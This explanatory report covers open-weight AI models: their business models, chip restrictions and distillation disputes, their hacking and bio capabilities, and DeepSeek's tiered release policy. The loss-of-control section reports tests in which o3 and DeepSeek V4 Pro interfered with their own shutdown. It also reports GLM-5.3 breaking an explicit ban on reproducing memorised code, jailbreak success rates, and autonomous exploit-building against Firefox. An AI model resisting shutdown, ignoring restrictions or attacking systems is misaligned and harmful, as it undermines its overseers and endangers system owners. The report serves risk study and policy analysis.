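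Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from hosting K3. In late August the talks were at an early stage, and the companies still had to agree on how to divide the revenue, how to check usage and what data Moonshot would receive. 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) explains why the method of dividing revenue matters. If a customer spends $100, a 30% share of the full price gives Moonshot $30, but if the cloud company first deducts, say, $60 for computing, Moonshot gets only $12.

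A 30% share of the full price could be a good deal for Moonshot. If running K3 costs Moonshot 70% of what it charges, it earns $30 on every $100 of sales whether the customer buys directly or through Amazon. If running the model costs less, direct sales are more profitable, provided that Moonshot has enough chips. If it has too few, Amazon's sales to customers Moonshot could not have served bring it extra income.

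Some smaller companies already pay. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange in July that it shares revenue from Kimi with Moonshot, but didn't give the percentage. DigitalOcean's chief executive has said his company pays for help running the models and for early access to the next generation.

The licence fees are unlikely to bring in much from independent Chinese hosts. The largest of them, SiliconFlow, reported revenue of about $7.7 million for 2025 in its prospectus, well below the limits in the Kimi and Qwen licences. Huxiu (虎嗅网) concludes that, for now, the licences mainly give developers a basis for negotiation.

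Alibaba depends less on such fees because, like Amazon, it can make money from the computing and storage customers use with a model. It has reason both to publish models that bring people to its cloud and to stop other clouds from selling those models without paying.

None of these figures shows that any of the companies earns enough from open models to pay for training. Z.ai's investors and Alibaba's other businesses can cover a shortfall, but investors can lose patience. Interconnects predicted that some Chinese open-weight companies would run into funding trouble before the end of 2026. That prediction does not fit Z.ai, but it could still prove right about companies with weaker sales.

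### How release could fade without a decision

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has roughly three times as many weights as Kimi K2.5. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token of text. K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token and V4 Pro uses 49 billion, so training K3 on as much text as V4 Pro would take about 2.1 times as much computation. If Epoch AI's estimate of 10^25 FLOPs for V4 Pro is right, that would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs for K3. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so the true figure could be quite different.

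Better methods have made part of the growth possible. Moonshot says its design changes and training methods make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability. 腾讯科技 estimates in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* that Moonshot has several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but few or none of the large systems built from the newer Blackwell chips. Moonshot has not said which chips it used.

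Moonshot plans to make Kimi K4 much larger than K3 and is looking for more Blackwell chips, which US rules are meant to keep out of China, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). Z.ai has also said its next model will be significantly larger.

Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them, but a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 made this much harder. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American pressure was already having an effect two weeks earlier, when TechNode reported that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion deal to lease AI chips to Tencent.

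Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a 2026 article in The Business Times. Moonshot would benefit if the rule were relaxed, so it has a reason to stress the damage.

Even so, the forecast helps show what would happen if releases slowed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the closed frontier at release. If each new model were also two months behind at release and Moonshot published one every six months, its best model would be eight months behind just before the next release. With a year between releases, it would be 14 months behind, so Moonshot would have no near-frontier model for about two months of each year.

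Other developers could fill that gap. If four companies took turns releasing a model every three months, and each model was two months behind the frontier at release, the best open-weight model would never be more than five months behind. Open release would fade only if nearly all the strong developers' new models came out much further behind at the same time. A chip shortage could cause this among Chinese companies, because it affects them together, but it would do much less harm to Amazon or Nvidia.

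Chinese companies have worked around earlier limits. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 despite being on a US trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology. TechNode reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 keeps pace with closed models, the new rule will look much less important. A long delay or a disappointing result would be early evidence that Chinese models are falling behind.

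### The dispute over distillation

American officials say that Chinese developers also depend on American models. In an April memorandum, the White House alleged that groups mainly based in China were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, though it also called legitimate distillation important to AI (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). In July, Moonshot faced allegations that it had improperly copied abilities from American models and used restricted Nvidia chips to develop K3 (Yu, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

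Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) also quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors. Moonshot credits K3's progress to its more efficient design and has published enough detail for other researchers to test some of the methods behind it.

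Both accounts could be partly right. A developer with good methods of its own can still save time and money through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. American companies can make this harder by blocking suspicious accounts, but they can't stop it completely while they sell access to millions of people. The best evidence would come from a long period in which Chinese developers had little access to new American models. If their releases fell steadily further behind during that period, distillation was probably essential.

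Distillation also becomes less useful as a developer catches up, because its models have less left to learn from stronger ones. It can help a company stay within a few months of the frontier but does little to help it take the lead. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they may stay near the frontier for years without taking the lead, which is when they would have the most to lose by publishing.

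### Which motives would survive success

A little-known company gains attention by giving away a good model. If it had the best model, customers would come anyway, and each outside company that hosted the model would take more valuable business from it. Moonshot's licence for K3 is consistent with this, since Moonshot began asking large hosts to pay once it had a model they badly wanted. Rivals would also learn more from a leader's published weights and methods than the leader could learn from theirs.

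The chip shortage gives Chinese developers a reason to keep releasing weights, since others can then run the models on their own computers. A better model attracts more users, and a larger one needs more computing power for each user. At two bytes per weight, K3 takes up 5.56 terabytes, so its weights alone would fill about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Unless Chinese companies get many more chips, they will rely more on other people's computers as their models succeed.

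Foreign customers' distrust is also unlikely to disappear as the models improve. A business has more to fear from sending data abroad when an AI agent works on its private code and accounts than when a chatbot drafts its emails. Alibaba would also still want to sell cloud services if its models were no longer behind.

Pressure from other open models weakens only if a developer pulls clearly ahead of them. Matching the best closed models would not be enough if DeepSeek or Xiaomi released a similar model a month later. Alibaba decided to open its flagship just as it was claiming scores close to those of Claude Fable 5, which suggests that this pressure can still outweigh the wish to keep a valuable model private.

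A company could keep many of these benefits without publishing everything at once by licensing the weights privately to a few trusted cloud companies. This would give it income and overseas computing power. Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google have already covered most of the terms such a deal would need. But other developers would still offer free alternatives, so private licensing would pay off only if the model were clearly better.

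## How dangerous released open-weight models already are

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can carry out some of the same kinds of attack. Developers have therefore already published weights with a level of hacking ability that another company considered dangerous. The evidence of danger is weaker for biological weapons and for loss of human control over AI.

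### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. According to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability soon. It gave trusted defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

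Anthropic's own staff raised the alarm about one of the company's models. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini soon got the model to bypass security protections and access sensitive data. The company's team of 15 in-house attackers said they knew within hours that this model was different. Outsiders had little way to check these claims because Anthropic had not released the model.

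Independent testers later confirmed much of this. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice. On AISI's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scored 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

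### How close open-weight models have come

AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that need over ten years' experience in security. AISI gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

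The other, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Open-weight models did worse here. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro fell short of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI gives these results less weight, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

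In July, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same simulated network and on the ExploitBench benchmark. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit. The testers switched off the American models' filters to see what those models could do at their best.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
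|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, and CAISI concludes that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

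Attempts are cheap enough to repeat. AISI estimated that, at the developers' listed prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude model. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A company that watches its network might well catch an attacker who has failed nine times before they can try a tenth.

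Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure AI models' hacking ability, judging difficulty by how long a task would take a human. It estimates that the length of task the best models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, The Decoder reports, and that open-weight models trail closed ones by the same 5.7 months. This implies that open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long. Extra computing power made a bigger difference, raising the length GPT-5.3-Codex could manage from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. If open-weight models respond similarly, an attacker could make up for the lag by letting the model use more tokens.

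### GLM-5.3

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The lab held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

In Z.ai's own tests, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models identify flaws in real software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits the whole improvement over GLM-5.2 to more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and more artificial practice environments.

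Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai launched the two models about two months apart.

The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model used one compromised program to reach other machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails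 the leading models.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code from training. Comparing the two versions makes a planted flaw easy to spot, but this doesn't work for undiscovered flaws because nobody has a clean copy of the program. Closed models also rely on remembered code, so the problem affects estimates of the models' abilities more than comparisons between models.

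### An attack on a real browser

Epoch AI's experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) avoids most of these problems because it used current software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for its security fixes before the fixed version reaches users. In the meantime, an attacker can read the fix, work out what flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version. In the experiment, GLM-5.3 received only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out.

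The model broke all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without a click or download. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox has several layers of protection, so a single flaw was usually not enough. For the most recent versions, the model combined a flaw that Mozilla was already fixing with another that had not been made public. Epoch's researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

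Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, because the researchers had to build a realistic test environment and try different approaches. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, which a criminal group could still afford. The next attack would cost much less, since the preparation is already done. A similar effort against Chrome cost about the same in total and failed.

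No provider blocked any of this work, although it looked almost exactly like a real attack. The researchers had told the model the work was a security exercise.

### Whether a threshold has been passed

In February 2026 OpenAI's framework class for GPT-5.3-Codex was "High" in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI model, and the company added safeguards before selling it. OpenAI chose the classification partly as a precaution, since it lacked firm evidence that the model could automate a whole attack. Four months later, GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks.

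It is less certain that an open-weight model has reached the level of Mythos Preview. When GLM-5.3 launched in August, CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier, which would place it near Mythos Preview. Barry puts it six to seven months behind, which would place it at the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Fasano and colleagues say that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making free models look dangerous, but Epoch's attack on Firefox supports the basic claim that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits on its own.

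Open-weight models differ from closed ones more in their safeguards than in their abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their full protections. AISI found that repeating a refused request a few times was enough to get DeepSeek V4 Pro to comply.

Z.ai's decision directly tests the assumption that developers will stop when they see danger, because the company publicly acknowledged the danger, waited two weeks and then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within days by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near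 the frontier.

### Biological weapons

In the first half of 2025, closed models reached the level at which developers add protections against biological weapons. That May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. Open-weight models have probably passed that level too, since DeepSeek V4 Pro matches the general ability of later closed models.

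Meta's bottleneck tests give more direct evidence. On biological threats, one open-weight model slightly outscored Muse Spark, which Meta rated high risk before safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

These tests measure knowledge, while making a weapon also takes practical skill. Active Site, a research group, ran a trial in mid-2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models in that trial are now well over a year old, and people with more experience might also want help. Still, the results suggest that a high score on a virology test does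 not prove that a model makes an attack much easier.

### Loss of control

A model can also be dangerous by doing things nobody asked it to do. Researchers often test this by giving a model a task, telling it that someone is about to shut it down, and checking whether it interferes, for example by editing the program that would turn it off. In a well-known 2025 version by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

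Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, assessed DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek published in August 2026. According to press reports of the November assessment, the model interfered with shutdown in 12% of trials with the provider's safeguards and in 40% without them, which is the relevant figure for downloaded copies.

Neither percentage measures how often the model would resist in ordinary use. Results on such tests can change a great deal with the wording of the instructions. A model told to finish its work no matter what may treat a shutdown as an obstacle because it weighs its instructions badly, even if it has no wish to survive. To escape human control, it would also need other skills, such as copying itself to new computers and paying for them.

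Irregular's tests found a similar but simpler failure. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answers, even though the researchers had explicitly forbidden it. This might do little harm to a company that uses such a model for office work. The risk is greater with an agent that can break into other machines, because the person directing it may not be able to keep it to the intended target. Pogorelec quotes Irregular's advice to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access.

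### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If a model never learns dangerous material, its safety doesn't depend on refusals that an attacker can remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. They used a keyword search to find suspicious documents, then a small language model to select which ones to drop. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

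The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models were still substantially worse than ordinary ones at answering questions about that material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. Filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

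*Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information when it is supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. This limitation matters more for agents, which can search the web. It is also unclear how well filtering works on much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the paper, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology in its training data.

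Results from other filters have been weaker. In an August 2025 experiment, Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin over chance by about a third. OpenAI's lighter filtering of gpt-oss made little difference. A filter's effect seems to depend heavily on how thorough it is.

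Filtering offers much less protection against hacking. A model that can write and repair software has learned most of what it needs to attack software. Few developers would give up programming ability, because many of their customers pay for it. And GLM-5.3 made its large gains through practice after the main training, so removing documents from the original data would not have prevented them.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

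Another approach is to make the weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusted the weights so the attack would fail. They reported that the resulting models withstood thousands of steps of harmful training.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested this and a similar method and found that small changes to the attack could defeat the protection. In some cases, changing the random order of the training examples was enough. The method protected against particular attacks, but a real attacker can choose others. Attackers can also keep trying after the weights are released, when the developer can no longer strengthen the defence.

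Özcan and colleagues note that researchers have criticised such methods for being easy to get around and weakening useful abilities, but think it is too early to dismiss them. They want developers who publish weights to spend much more on making those weights safe. For now, none of these methods would let a developer publish a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 and be confident that people could not misuse it.

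Filtering looks like the more promising of the two approaches for biology. A developer can remove most detailed material on dangerous viruses without losing many customers, and someone who wants to put it back needs the right text and the skill to train a model on it. That would stop many novices. It would be less effective against governments and well-funded groups with their own biologists, though they also need the model's help less.

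### Whether the harm matches the tests

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Models have become much better at hacking since then. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 removed the main obstacle for attackers by letting them run a capable hacking agent without a company watching. Saxe expects a black market in which criminals rent out access to open-weight models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

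People who doubt that the danger is so great can point to what the tests leave out. In AISI's simulated network, the attacker starts with access, meets no defenders and has a deliberately built path to the goal. Real criminals also have to choose targets, avoid the police and turn stolen data into money, and an exploit helps with none of this. Many already succeed with stolen passwords and fake emails, so they may have little need for more sophisticated attacks.

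A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence for either view. Nobody sees what people do with downloaded weights, and a company that investigates a break-in can rarely tell which model, if any, wrote the attacker's code. Open-weight models could play a part in many attacks without anyone knowing.

Data on real attacks could provide better evidence. If models like GLM-5.3 are changing what criminals do, criminals should be attacking flaws sooner after they are fixed, and more often, than before August 2026. The change should be largest in open-source software, where anyone can read the fixes. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

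Few people can run the largest open-weight models on their own machines, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the general performance of frontier models within a year. If hacking ability follows the same path, a model that hacks as well as GLM-5.3 could run on a powerful home computer by some time in 2027.

### How open-weight models help defenders

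Defenders can use these abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software could do similar work with downloaded weights, without applying to a programme like Glasswing.

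Saxe objects that Anthropic's restrictions kept Mythos from many defenders just as attackers gained a model that nobody could take away. A closed model's filters can also hinder legitimate security work, because attackers and defenders may make the same requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack on its systems.

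But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. The Firefox experiment shows that attackers can use the fix as a guide during this delay. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers release fixes faster and keep them private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

Restricting Mythos Preview gave Glasswing's members a little under five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A browser maker can fix many vulnerabilities and distribute the patches in that time, but a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates may still be running the same vulnerable software years later.

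## DeepSeek's December 2026 conditions for releasing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek first stated in writing the conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights, in a 12-page summary of its internal policy on systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models). DeepSeek will compare each new model with those other developers already offer. It can release a model much as before if it trails the best open-weight models, but a model that matches the best closed ones must pass the strictest checks.

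The document was gone from DeepSeek's website by December 4, though readers had saved copies, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it.

### What DeepSeek tests before a release

DeepSeek bases its policy on the view that frontier models may already be able to cause harm on this scale, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). The policy covers four areas of risk.

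| Risk area | What DeepSeek looks for |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | the ability to attack computer systems on a large scale |
| Chemical and biological | help with designing, developing, obtaining, spreading or using such weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions |
| Loss of control | people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down the model |

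Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself, building other AI systems, resisting changes to its goals, and seeking power. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek's evaluators must establish what a model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the risk left after available safeguards is acceptable.

刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek looks at tendencies because it distinguishes a model that can deceive people but rarely does from one that deceives them often. A low tendency to deceive is more reassuring in a hosted model than in published weights, which users can retrain.

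DeepSeek approves hosted access (through its website and API) separately from the release of weights, so a model can pass for hosted use and fail for download. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek repeats the tests in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. In Concordia AI's November assessment, which DeepSeek commissioned, V4 Pro interfered with its own shutdown more than three times as often without those filters.

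Switching off the filters does not remove the refusals a model learned in training. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by retraining the model as an attacker would. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no such retraining, so DeepSeek's tests may understate what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek assigns each model it is considering for release to one of three tiers, L1, L2 or L3, separately for each risk area. It ignores the model's overall ranking because a model that is average overall could still be the most dangerous one available in a single area.

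Suppose that in one area a candidate scores s, the strongest open-weight model scores o, and the best closed model scores c. The tiers then work as follows.

| Tier | Score | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | s < o | complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | o ≤ s < c | compare the model's risks with fixed red lines, put safeguards in place, consider releasing in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee |
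| L3 | s ≥ c | get the committee's approval and document a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines |

At L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prefer safeguards that still work after release, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. This favours removing dangerous material from the training data over adding filters to a server. Removing such material is more promising for biology than for hacking.

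The highest tier a model reaches in any of the four risk areas applies to the whole model, because a developer cannot release its weights for some areas and withhold them for others. DeepSeek would have to treat a model as L3 if it matched the best closed model at persuasion, even if it were L1 in hacking, biology and loss of control.

The L3 conditions apply only to releasing weights, so DeepSeek could still sell access to a model whose weights it withholds. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) warns that customers outside China may be able to use the company's best models only through its API, and may have to run older or less risky ones on their own machines.

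### How a rival's release changes the tier

An example with invented scores shows how the tiers move. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 55 for hacking ability, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has three candidates. A rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65.

| DeepSeek's candidate | Tier before the rival's release | Tier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | L1 | L1 |
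| 60 | L2 | L1 |
| 82 | L3 | L3 |

The candidate that scores 60 is as good at hacking as before, but attackers can now download a better model, so publishing the candidate would add less danger. DeepSeek's procedure applies this marginal-risk reasoning by no longer requiring the red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

Progress in closed models can loosen the conditions too. If an American company launched a closed model scoring 90, DeepSeek's candidate, which scored 82, would fall from L3 to L2, and DeepSeek would no longer need to document a safety margin. Marginal risk doesn't justify this change nearly as well, because attackers would not have gained free use of the stronger model.

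Rising ability therefore need not stop DeepSeek from publishing. If every developer's score rose by 20 points a year, the candidate at 50 would have successors at 70 and then 90, while the strongest open-weight model would go from 55 to 75 and then 95. Each successor would still be L1, even though the last would score higher than the best closed model did at the start. DeepSeek's own releases can also make a later model L1. Once it has published a model that scores 60, a cheaper version that scores 58 is L1, if DeepSeek counts its own models among the open ones it compares against.

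A DeepSeek model as far behind the closed frontier as today's best open-weight models would usually be L1 or L2, and would still be near-frontier. DeepSeek could follow this policy fully for years and keep releasing near-frontier models, as long as they didn't cross the red lines.

### Why the choice of test matters

A model's tier can depend heavily on the choice of test. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym but was far behind on ExploitBench. If DeepSeek had built GLM-5.3 and used Mythos 5 as its closed reference, the model would have been L3 based on CyberGym but below L3 based on ExploitBench.

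ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. Judgement lets its evaluators discount a misleading benchmark, but also lets them give more weight to results that make release easier. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

DeepSeek may also struggle to measure closed models accurately. CAISI and AISI tested American models with the filters switched off, but DeepSeek, as an ordinary customer, would have many dangerous requests blocked. The closed models would then look weaker than they are, so more of DeepSeek's candidates would count as L3 and DeepSeek would be more cautious. Including models available only to selected organisations, as Claude Mythos Preview was, would raise the closed reference score, so fewer candidates would count as L3.

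### How far the red lines prevent drift

DeepSeek's red lines are meant to mark dangers it should not accept, whatever its rivals do. It takes them from version 2.0 of a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five red lines across the four risk areas, according to 观察者网. The framework describes each risk by where people use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which ability would make it possible. When DeepSeek publishes weights, it can't know who will run the model or where.

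These red lines matter most when DeepSeek is about to take the lead. In the invented scores from before the rival's release, the strongest open-weight model scores 55, so a candidate that scored 72 would be L2. If a red line were set at 70, the red-line analysis would show that the candidate had crossed it, and DeepSeek would presumably withhold the weights.

If a less cautious developer then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's candidate becomes L1. The policy does not call for a red-line analysis at L1, so DeepSeek could publish a model beyond its own red line through the ordinary procedure, even though the red line would have stopped it from being the first to release such a model.

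The ordinary assessment might still stop the release. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, and its options then include pausing the release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026). According to 程, DeepSeek's risk estimates must also record the likelihood and severity of each harm, the uncertainty of the estimate, and how much the model adds to the danger, both by itself and cumulatively.

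The cumulative estimate partly addresses the objection from Özcan and colleagues that many small steps can add up to a large danger, but DeepSeek hasn't announced a limit on the total. When a stronger model is already available to download, evaluators can easily conclude that a weaker one adds almost no danger.

This gap would close if every capable developer adopted the same policy and set the same red lines. The first model to cross a red line would then be stronger than every earlier open-weight model, so it would be at least L2 and its developer would have to carry out the analysis. But a single developer that didn't do this would reopen the gap, and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how easily that could happen.

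Whether L3 amounts to a ban depends on how the red lines compare with the capabilities of today's closed models. OpenAI has already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. If DeepSeek's red line for hacking is near that level, DeepSeek could not publish a model that matched Astra, because it would have no safety margin. If the line is much higher, DeepSeek could publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones.

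### Moving tiers and fixed thresholds

Read strictly, the rule OpenAI used for gpt-oss does not raise a threshold when rivals pass it. With a fixed limit of 58, a developer following that rule would not publish a candidate that scored 60, before or after the rival's release. DeepSeek could publish the same candidate at either time, but would need fewer approvals after the release.

A fixed limit prevents a developer's standards from drifting, but it is hard to keep once others ignore it. DeepSeek's rule restricts the company most when its own decision makes the most difference, which may make the company more likely to follow it. But the rule gives little protection after someone else has published a dangerous model.

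DeepSeek's rule can also be stricter than a fixed threshold. A model that beats every other open-weight model in one of the four areas needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, even if all of these models are harmless. Under a fixed threshold, a developer could publish that model without any special procedure. DeepSeek could avoid the extra work by staying slightly behind the leading open-weight model in each area.

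### Who enforces the policy

DeepSeek's own AI science and technology ethics committee must approve the release of any weights at L2 or L3. It also oversees the risk management policy, reviews major changes to it and receives reports of serious incidents. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

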